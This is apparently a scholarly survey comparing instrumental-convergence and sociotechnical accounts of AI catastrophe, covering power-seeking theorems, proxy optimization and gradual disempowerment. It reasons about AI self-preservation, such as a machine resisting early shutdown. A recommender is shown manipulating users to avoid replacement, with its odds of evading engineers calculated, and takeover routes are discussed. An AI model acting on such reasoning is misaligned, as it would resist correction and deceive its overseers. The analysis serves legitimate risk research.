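Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with nearly every goal, misaligned systems will tend to seek it, and designers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives no reason to seek power. Carlsmith thought power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition.

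### A goal that the agent can finish

An agent may keep acquiring resources even if, as a precaution, we give it a modest goal that it can complete. Bostrom considers an expected-utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine still cannot be completely certain that it has made 32 clips that meet the specification, and it would have the same doubt about a target of exactly one million. Because it acts on probabilities, it will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, if no other action has a higher expected utility.

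Each further test adds so little that a small penalty can remove the incentive to run it. Suppose the machine scores success as 1 and failure as 0, and is 99% sure of success when it finishes. A first recount, with repairs if necessary, would raise this to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009. A second would raise it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. If each recount lowers the score by 0.001, the machine makes the first and skips the second. If there is no penalty, it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom includes this condition, saying that such an agent could pursue resources without limit only if doing so had no relevant downside for it.

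The cost restrains the agent only if it appears in the agent's own utility function. The factory's owner pays for the electricity, but the machine will ignore the bill if its objective counts only paperclips. In both accounts, what the objective leaves out determines whether the agent has any reason to stop.

A penalty for further action also does little while the job is unfinished. Suppose engineers come to switch the machine off after 20 clips. If it lets them, its chance of success falls from 99% to zero, so it would accept any penalty below 0.99 to stop them, if it could. A penalty of 0.001 per action would not deter it. Designers can therefore remove the machine's incentive to continue forever by combining a finishable goal with a penalty for further action, but it would still have an incentive to resist an early shutdown.

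### Turner's theorem in a case with four outcomes

Bostrom argued from examples, and in 2021 Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim. A small case illustrates how their counting works. An agent can choose among three outcomes if it stays on, and a fourth follows if engineers switch it off. Nobody knows how much the agent values any of the four, so we can treat each reward as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties vanishingly unlikely. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require the agent to stay on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes for staying on, the probability would be 99/100.

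Turner and colleagues compared each goal with all the goals that result from swapping its rewards between states, so they did not need independent draws. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, they can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward falls on an outcome that requires staying on. The same count holds for any four different numbers, and in this sense "most" goals favour staying on.

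Their general setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the four-outcome case, suppose that rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and that the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. The power of the off state is then 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the state from which the agent can still choose among three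 outcomes is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and the agent can reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding action. One set contains a copy of another if the smaller set fits inside the larger after some relabelling of states. In Thorstad's statement of the result, at least as many reassignments of the rewards then favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Researchers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, and almost any richer set of futures contains a copy of that. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

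### What happens to the figure after training

To get the figure of 3/4, we assume that the agent chooses optimally and that we know so little about its goal that every reassignment of the rewards is equally likely. Mathematicians call the second assumption symmetry.

Developers use training to break this symmetry. Suppose training succeeds 90% of the time in producing a goal that is best served by switching off when engineers ask, and the symmetry still holds in the other 10%. Staying on is then optimal with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%. Adding more outcomes has little effect, since even a million ways of staying on would raise the probability only to just under 10%.

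Training could also push in the opposite direction. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, which an agent can't do if it is shut off. If 90% of training runs produced a goal best served by staying on, the probability would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/4, or 97.5%. In both examples, the result depends almost entirely on training rather than on the number of outcomes.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took a step towards this more realistic problem by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training. They concluded that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this is a formal argument, not an experiment, and that it still assumes training gives the agent a definite goal.

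### Useful, likely and catastrophic

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates claims that need separate support. The weakest, which he calls "goal realization", is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic goal pursuit" adds that they would do so to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom infers goal pursuit from goal realization, and Carlsmith's conclusion requires catastrophic goal pursuit.

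Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to this kind of doubt, similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without trying to destroy its competitors, partly because it may give some weight to the people who live in them.

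The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples, but under the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine might have none. The dispute is therefore about how badly training is likely to fail. Thorstad expects almost any system to be somewhat misaligned, since even an agent that values green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that cares about something else enough to outweigh it.

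The known examples of agents that learned the wrong goal are much milder, and many come from very simple systems. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to seek keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them instead of opening chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model with broad knowledge of human affairs would make such a crude mistake. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from Stuart Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

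That exchange is weak evidence about how agents behave. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it when the action helps with a task, so researchers now test models' actions as well as their answers. Thorstad has a stronger point about the burden of proof, because a few misplaced keys do not establish that training will produce agents willing to disempower humanity.

### Counting sheep in Dreamland

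Thorstad's objections to the theorem are more serious. The first is that an agent that avoids shutdown need not be seeking control over people. An agent that wanted only to save whales would also have a reason to stay on. Carlsmith uses shutdown avoidance mainly at a later stage of the argument, to answer the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous agent off.

He then imagines that designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. There it can only do harmless internal work, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, so by Turner's counting most goals favour going there. If we accept this result, we can easily avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. One could object that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting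 states are much the same, but anyone who makes this objection can no longer use the number of states to predict behaviour.

The four-outcome case has the same weakness. If the agent always values the three outcomes of staying on equally, they count as one outcome, and the probability that staying on is optimal drops from 3/4 to 1/2. A defender of the theorem can say that real outcomes differ in ways that matter for many goals, while imaginary flocks of sheep are much alike. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such claim.

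Thorstad also questions what we can learn about any actual agent by swapping its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we randomly shuffled the values he gives these four options, a crime would rank first three times in four. Yet his honesty is not mostly luck, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values at random. An AI system's training does not do so either, even if it is far from perfect.

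### Better odds, but for different things

The usual list of instrumental goals may not follow even if we assume that an agent's desires are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires and asks what she would choose. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

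Gallow proves that a random agent facing a single choice between two options with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either one. The figure of 3/4 is higher because, in the four-outcome case, an agent that stays on controls the later choice and can pick the outcome it likes best. If chance picked among the three outcomes instead, staying on would be worth only their average. A random agent would then be just as likely to prefer the off state, given Gallow's assumption that rewards are spread evenly around a common mean.

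Gallow does find three biases, including one towards keeping more choices for later and another towards options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome could be wonderful or terrible for a random agent, while a gamble over many outcomes tends to be middling, so the best of several options is more often a fairly certain one. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses among three options that differ in how much they leave to chance, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This tendency is real, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting disaster.

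The remaining bias he finds is towards preserving one's desires, which agrees with Bostrom. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to pursue a goal it has.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying. The agent may also have to give up some reward to stay on, perhaps because it must outwit its engineers. In the four-outcome case, with rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, staying on is the better choice with a probability of only about 1/2 if it reduces the agent's reward by 0.25, and about 27% if it reduces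 the reward by 0.5.

### A dollar for a stick of gum

Bostrom's thesis is about what would help, or "promote", an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the action has to be compared with something, and comparing it with doing nothing does not always work. Suppose an applicant will get a job unless she pesters the employer. Doing nothing promotes her goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does.

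Acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would promote nearly any goal, but agents will rarely face only those two options, and people could prevent that situation by giving every agent access to a moderate amount. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be dangerous, but it does not promote nearly every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

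The paperclip machine suggests a partial answer to Sharadin. An expected-utility maximizer that was even slightly unsure of getting the gum might use the rest of the million to improve its chances, for example by paying a second person to go to another shop. But its chances would improve so little that almost any drawback to acquiring the money would outweigh the gain. An agent with a modest goal may therefore have a reason to acquire extreme resources, but one far too weak to affect what it does.

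### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He was replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*, in which Thorstad had already drawn his main distinction. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

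He argues that survival normally increases power in this sense, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it. He and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. In the decisions Gallow considers most realistic, different acts never lead to exactly the same outcome. A world in which Sia survives and does nothing therefore differs from one in which she is dead, and she might care about the difference.

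Most real options are hard to compare in this way because each opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions when there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

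An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the position that rules that outcome out, because it is then certain to be content. In the other position, the probability is only 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the position where that outcome has a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3. We cannot say which position gives an agent more useful power until we know which kind of agent it is.

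An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for an expected-utility maximizer. Near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent with a good chance of gaining it would have an incentive to try, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt had serious drawbacks. In a world with many powerful agents, where none has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power, we might be able to predict relatively little about an AI agent's behavior from instrumental convergence.

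Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. If some friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. They compete for power only when they want different things and stop giving way. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he points out that precise odds matter less in this debate than they seem to, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's even odds on survival are therefore not very reassuring.

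### Most goals and most plans

Some writers try to avoid the argument about goals by locating the danger in the task. They argue that most plans that would succeed at a task as difficult as building a working copy of a human brain in software would also kill everyone, whatever the planner wanted. Turner has since pointed out that this claim about *plans* differs from instrumental convergence, which is the claim that most *goals* give an agent a reason to act in similar ways, such as seeking power.

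Turner argues that both claims depend on how the agent chooses. Suppose 95 of the 100 plans that would work are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random will pick a dangerous plan 95% of the time. An agent that rejects dangerous plans and keeps looking will find one of the other five or give up. The world determines how much success an agent loses by being careful, but whether it is careful depends on how it chooses plans. The danger comes entirely from the task only if no safe plan would work.

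The proportion of dangerous plans still matters because real safety checks are imperfect. Suppose the agent's check passes all five safe plans and rejects 90% of the 95 dangerous ones. About 9.5 dangerous plans would remain alongside the five safe ones, so an agent choosing among them at random would pick a dangerous plan almost two times in three. Turner is right that this result depends on the agent, but even a fairly careful agent could be dangerous if safe plans were rare enough.

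### What the critics leave in place

Thorstad and Gallow argue that the case for catastrophe is incomplete, not that capable agents will be safe. Clark also offers a version of the incentive argument that doesn't depend on counting possible goals. If a goal takes time, an agent will achieve less of it if people shut it down early. Other things being equal, the agent therefore gains from anything that makes people less likely to shut it down. An agent that cared about human welfare would not kill people for this reason, but it might still try to influence the few who could overrule it.

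Clark restricts the argument to agents that regard their goal as settled and expect no benefit from correction. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer that people keep control of its off switch, and some shutdown proposals work by giving the agent preferences to which the argument does not apply. Clark also concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, is not enough to make a prediction.

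The account still offers a good argument for a conditional claim. A capable planner with a settled goal and unfinished work has a reason to avoid shutdown, and it will probably act on that reason if doing so takes little effort and doesn't conflict with anything else it cares about. Fewer goals give an agent reason to gather resources without limit, since a moderate amount serves many goals nearly as well. To conclude that humans would lose control, a defender of the account also has to show that training could produce an agent that gives people very little weight, and that such an agent would have a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power. Counting the goals that these means serve can't establish either point.

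## Where the predictions agree and where they differ

Both accounts predict that an AI system working hard enough at a limited objective will damage some of what the objective leaves out. They differ on whether the system will also resist the people who try to correct it, and therefore on how much damage to expect.

### What happens to the quantities left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the shared prediction. In their model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective is a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy score is as high as possible.

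Their main example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of these four attributes. Attention is finite, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The recommender's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the program starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the program shifts toward revenue and engagement, the two attributes it scores, all four reach 5 and utility rises to 20, the highest possible. Utility then falls to 16 when the scored attributes reach 7 and the other two drop to 1, and to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being hit zero. The program doesn't stop at the peak because its proxy score rises at every stage, from 2 to 10 to 14 and finally to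 about 14.1. A designer who checked the program early would have seen a real improvement, so early success is weak evidence that an objective is safe to keep.

The general result has the same logic. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to get a higher score. That may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Two conditions together make the final outcome arbitrarily bad. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains. The first condition tends to hold when people value each additional unit of something less as they get more of it.

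Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy always rewards more of what it scores, that nobody changes the proxy, and that the robot eventually gets as close as possible to the top score. The theorem therefore does not cover a thermostat that stops at 20 degrees, or a weak program that stops improving halfway to the top score.

The proof does not depend on the robot wanting to survive or gain power, so *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) lists it among the arguments for catastrophic risk that do not rely on instrumental convergence. Proponents of the sociotechnical account can naturally cite it. But people who worry about instrumental convergence can cite it too, because of the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose.

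In this model, the person inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, the robot could destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in its score, so the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The model therefore includes the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to free resources for the scored ones. The person can then gain by scoring the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, and updating the list as the world changes. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

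In the model, the robot always obeys the off signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy requires a robot that does not hinder the person's ability to adjust its objective. According to the instrumental-convergence account, a capable planner may have reason to hinder it. The theorem explains why people need to keep correcting an AI system, but instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that they always can.

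The model also leaves out much of the sociotechnical account. In it, a single person sets the objective, suffers when it goes wrong, and can see the state of the world at every inspection. But a social media company sets its recommender's objective, and its users lose sleep as a result. Even a program that accepts correction will go uncorrected if the people who can correct it are making money from it, or if nobody measures the harm.

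### What a recommender loses when engineers replace it

Whether a program has a reason to resist replacement depends on what its objective counts. Suppose a recommender would serve a user 10 visits a week for 12 weeks, but there is a 50% chance that engineers will replace it after the first week. If its objective counts only the visits it serves itself, its expected total is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 10 = 65 visits, compared with 120 if it were certain not to be replaced. If it could remove the threat by giving up 2 visits, perhaps by showing users dull posts that praise the current recommender, its expected total would rise from 65 to 118.

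Now suppose the objective counts all visits to the site, whichever program serves them, and the successor would also bring in 10 a week. The total is 120 with or without the replacement, so no visits are lost. Giving up 2 visits to prevent the replacement would lower the total. The program is as capable as before and still plans 12 weeks ahead, but it no longer has a reason to resist.

If the visits come from late-night political quarrels, the user loses the same sleep under either objective. Replacing the program doesn't help her if the successor also maximizes visits. Harm to users and resistance to replacement therefore have separate causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

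The second objective has a weakness, because engineers often replace a program in order to change what it does. Suppose the recommender has already steered a user's tastes so that she visits 12 times a week instead of 10. There is a 50% chance that the engineers will install a gentler program after the first week, which would bring her back to 10. Over the remaining 11 weeks, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × 11 = 11 visits, even though the objective also counts visits made under the new program. The recommender again has a reason to resist replacement, this time when the replacement would help the user. Counting a successor's visits makes a program indifferent to routine upgrades, but it can still have a reason to resist a successor with better aims.

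Oversight can outweigh the motive to stay. Suppose the program that counts only its own visits might fail in its attempt to stay, and that the engineers would notice a failure and be certain to replace it. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of visits is 8 + 110*p*, after subtracting the 2 given up to make the attempt. That exceeds the 65 expected without an attempt only if *p* is above about 52%, so the program would not make the attempt if it estimated that the engineers would catch it half the time. If a failed attempt carried no penalty, a 4% chance of success would be enough to make it worthwhile.

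People can have the same incentive to prevent a program's replacement. A product manager whose bonus depends on the visits a particular recommender generates also loses when engineers replace it, and unlike the recommender, she can argue in meetings for keeping it. If a harmful program stays in use for years, we should find out who benefits from it before concluding that the program defended itself.

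### Where a test could separate the accounts

Engineers could test both accounts by changing the recommender's objective in two ways. In one version, they count visits to its successors as well as its own, but leave out users' well-being. The instrumental-convergence account predicts that the recommender will resist an equally good replacement less, and the sociotechnical account predicts that users will fare no better. In the other version, engineers add a good measure of well-being but still count only the recommender's own results. The sociotechnical account predicts less harm to users, while the instrumental-convergence account predicts that a capable enough recommender will still have a reason to stay in operation.

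Other changes also lead to different predictions:

| | Sociotechnical account | Instrumental-convergence account |
|---|---|---|
| **The system becomes more capable** | It pushes the scored quantities further at the expense of the rest. Crude systems can already do serious harm. | There is little danger until the system understands its situation and can plan. The danger then grows as resistance becomes easier. |
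| **It plans further ahead** | It gains more from changing people's habits and tastes, and the harm takes longer to appear. | It gains more from avoiding replacement and gathering resources, because it has longer to use them. |
| **More copies or systems go into use** | Harm grows with the number of people affected, and with the number of organisations that share a supplier. | There are more chances for one system to go badly wrong, and one may be enough. |
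| **Oversight becomes stricter** | Harm falls if the overseers measure what the objective omits and have a reason to act on it. | Resistance falls while the overseers can detect it. A capable system may hide it or try to weaken them. |
| **Who suffers first** | People with little say over the objective, such as tenants, patients and users. | People who can stop the system, and people who own what it needs. |
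| **What would count against the account** | Heavy optimization leaves the omitted quantities unharmed, or changing the objective and the incentives around it makes no difference. | Capable planners with unfinished goals regularly pass up easy, low-risk ways to avoid shutdown, although nobody trained them to. |

Both accounts predict that greater capability will make things worse, so we could not tell which is right from a general rise in incidents as models improve. The number of deployments is more informative. If 100 independent systems each have a 1% chance of a disastrous failure, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Großmann notes that rare failures add up at large scale. In a forum discussion of Leonard Dung's *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a commenter applies this to takeover, pointing out that every later, sufficiently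 capable system must also avoid catastrophic misalignment unless the earlier ones can stop it.

But copies of the same model are far from independent. If they all share a flaw, the number of copies affects the size of the disaster more than its probability. On the sociotechnical account, harm may also occur without any single system failing. Großmann argues that systems can each do what their users want and still be harmful collectively. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. The rent-setting cases fit this pattern, since the clearest sign of coordination appeared where many buildings used the same program.

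The last row of the table is hard to apply to the instrumental-convergence account. An agent that accepts shutdown in a test may have no wish to resist, or it may have worked out that resistance would fail. A proponent who always chose the second explanation would make the account impossible to refute. As with the sociotechnical account, researchers have to state their assumptions in advance, in this case about what the agent can know, how likely resistance is to succeed and what the agent has to lose.

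### A sudden takeover or a slow collapse

The accounts also suggest different ways for harm to become an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive route from an accumulative one. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligence that seeks resources and protects itself as a means to some misaligned goal, so the argument for this route relies heavily on instrumental convergence. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Sociotechnical researchers already study most of these disruptions as harms.

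Kasirzadeh compares the two routes to catastrophe by where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, reaches nearly every part of society and accelerates in a single direction, because each gain in resources makes the next gain easier. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many different AI systems, each of which disturbs only some parts of society. Their combined effects are dangerous because they leave institutions less able to repair each new disruption.

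She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Governments under pressure at home become involved in wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilization on its own, and a healthier society might have survived the attack.

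One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that modern societies are much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but trade and everyday life largely recovered, so it does little to show that recovery would be impossible. To support her scenario, she would need to explain why the institutions that rebuild after a crisis would fail everywhere at once, and for long enough to make the loss permanent.

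Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages people to monitor connections that a simpler account leaves out. She proposes networks of regulators that share data, and simulations of how harms combine. These proposals show that her hypothesis can be useful, but they don't make it testable yet, because she leaves locating the critical thresholds to later research. Without those thresholds, almost any period of trouble could look like the approach to a collapse.

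Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society moving toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas he expects strikes, political movements, bans and conflict to change the course of events. Suppose, for example, that a society has 20 units of resilience and needs at least 10 to survive a shock. If AI systems destroy 3 units a year and repairs restore 2, the society falls below the threshold in the eleventh year. If people respond to the damage by restoring 3 units a year, its resilience stays at 20.

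Jedlička somewhat overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, because her diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries. But she gives little reason to expect damage to accumulate faster than it is repaired over the long term. Jedlička's mechanisms do not guarantee safety. In his view, fear of advanced AI could cause a sharp break in society before the technology arrives, so opposition might replace a slow decline with a sudden conflict.

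The decisive route faces an objection from Sharadin, who argued that for many goals an extreme amount of power adds little to a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system far superior to people could take control easily, so even a modest benefit might justify it. They also expect developers to build agents with open-ended goals, which have no natural limit in time or space, so more power stays useful. An agent with a more direct way to achieve its goal may be able to use it and seek power as well, just as people who drink enough water still look after their health in other ways.

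These replies show more convincingly that takeover would be attractive to such a system than that such a system will exist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explicitly assume an AI that can dominate humanity, and they call the argument credible rather than established. If several systems of similar ability watch one another, taking control is no longer easy, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts relatively little in a world with many powerful agents. Preventing takeover would not remove the danger. The usual remedy is an AI that reliably does what people want, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates a substantial risk of its own. A small group who controlled such a system could use it to dominate everyone else, even if no AI sought power.

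### Losing influence without a takeover

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route still ends with a dramatic shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that needs neither a shock nor an agent that seizes control. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A company that needs workers and customers, for example, has to offer people something. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

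AI could remove this dependence if it becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly every task. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner can buy robots that make hammers faster than the staff do, and AI agents that run the office. If the company keeps its workers while its competitors replace theirs, it may go out of business. Each employer has an ordinary reason to automate, and none intends to reduce humanity's influence over the economy.

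Governments might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and can often ignore the public as a result. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also have less reason to educate its people or respect their votes, and one with automated police and soldiers would not have to worry about them refusing orders. Rentier states are the best evidence in the argument because they already exist, but they are imperfect evidence. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a shift to oil income.

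Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct $90 of the $100 spent in an economy. The economy then grows to $1,000, of which people direct $200. They can buy more than twice as much as before, but their share has dropped from 90% to 20%. This relative disempowerment might feel like prosperity. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses used their larger share to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that some people could no longer afford necessities.

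Persistent goal pursuit matters in this story because companies compete for profit and governments for security over decades, and AI lets them do so with less need for people. The AI systems don't have to plan for their own survival. Some might be simple, and all of them might do what their users ask. The mechanism is therefore the same as in the sociotechnical accounts, but on a much larger scale and with goals that leave out human influence.

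### Whether people could stop the decline

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may fail to restrain the economy, and an alert public may fail to restrain the government, because influence can flow in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a new dependence elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they do depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes. This is a real danger, but it does not show that redistribution must fail. Pensioners already receive much of their income from the state, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them because they vote and elections still decide who governs.

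*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for AI agents, relies on this kind of political power. Humans would keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and could tax and redistribute the assets of A-corps. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is less optimistic. In its model, the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI stops needing their cooperation. The AI's self-interest protects people only while its dependence on them and its losses from a conflict together exceed the share of resources that people need.

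For example, suppose that people need resources worth 10, the AI's dependence on people is worth 6 to it, and it would lose 5 in a conflict. People are protected because the total of 11 exceeds 10. If automation reduces the dependence to 2, the total falls to 7 and they are no longer protected, even though nobody has broken a law or started a fight. According to the paper, laws could still protect people if they remained binding after people lost their bargaining power, so its disagreement with *How to Count AIs* is about whether laws would remain binding. The model also assumes that the AI wants resources people have, so this gradual account still relies on part of the instrumental-convergence argument.

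*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might manage difficult problems better while giving them more effective control over the results. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate has not obviously lost power, but she can choose another surgeon next time. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society that could no longer take back the decisions it had handed over. Handing over a task is easier to defend if people can take it back without unacceptable losses.

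The same post argues that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas a takeover may not be apparent until it is too late. It rates gradual disempowerment as 10 times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or extreme concentration of power, though this is a guess with no calculation behind it. The reasoning identifies an important advantage of slow harms, but that advantage depends on people noticing the problem and still being able to act. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice during an economic boom. As *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out, "gradual" may also mean only a few years. That could be less time than a legislature needs to agree on a law.

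That commentary treats the routes as successive problems. People first have to build AI systems that do not betray them, and then keep their influence in a world full of systems that work as intended. The problems could also overlap. A company that has already given AI agents control of its accounts, servers and hiring has made a takeover easier for any agent that pursues one. In the recommender's calculation, resisting replacement would then have a smaller downside and a better chance of success. The slow handovers in the sociotechnical account could therefore create the conditions for the danger described in the instrumental-convergence account.

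Researchers can look for a loss of human influence before it becomes a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview carried by Homeland Security Newswire, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. He is especially concerned about "agenda control", in which people still make the choice but an AI has selected the options. For example, a board might choose carefully among three suppliers without knowing that the software had rejected 297 others.

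These measures are hard to interpret alone. A hospital may override its software less often because the doctors have stopped checking its output, or because the software has become more accurate. One test is to insert a few known errors and see whether the doctors catch them. If they do, and the hospital can still run without the software for a week, a falling override rate is little cause for alarm. If they miss the errors and cannot work without the software, the hospital has lost some control over its decisions, even if its patients are doing well.

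## How consistent an agent each account needs

The instrumental-convergence account requires an agent to be somewhat coherent, because collecting servers this week to use next month makes sense only if the agent's goals will be much the same next month. Some of the account's proponents expect capable agents to become almost perfectly coherent, because incoherent choices waste resources. The sociotechnical account requires only that a program's effects go in the same direction on average, which can be true of even a very erratic program.

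### Paying to end up where you started

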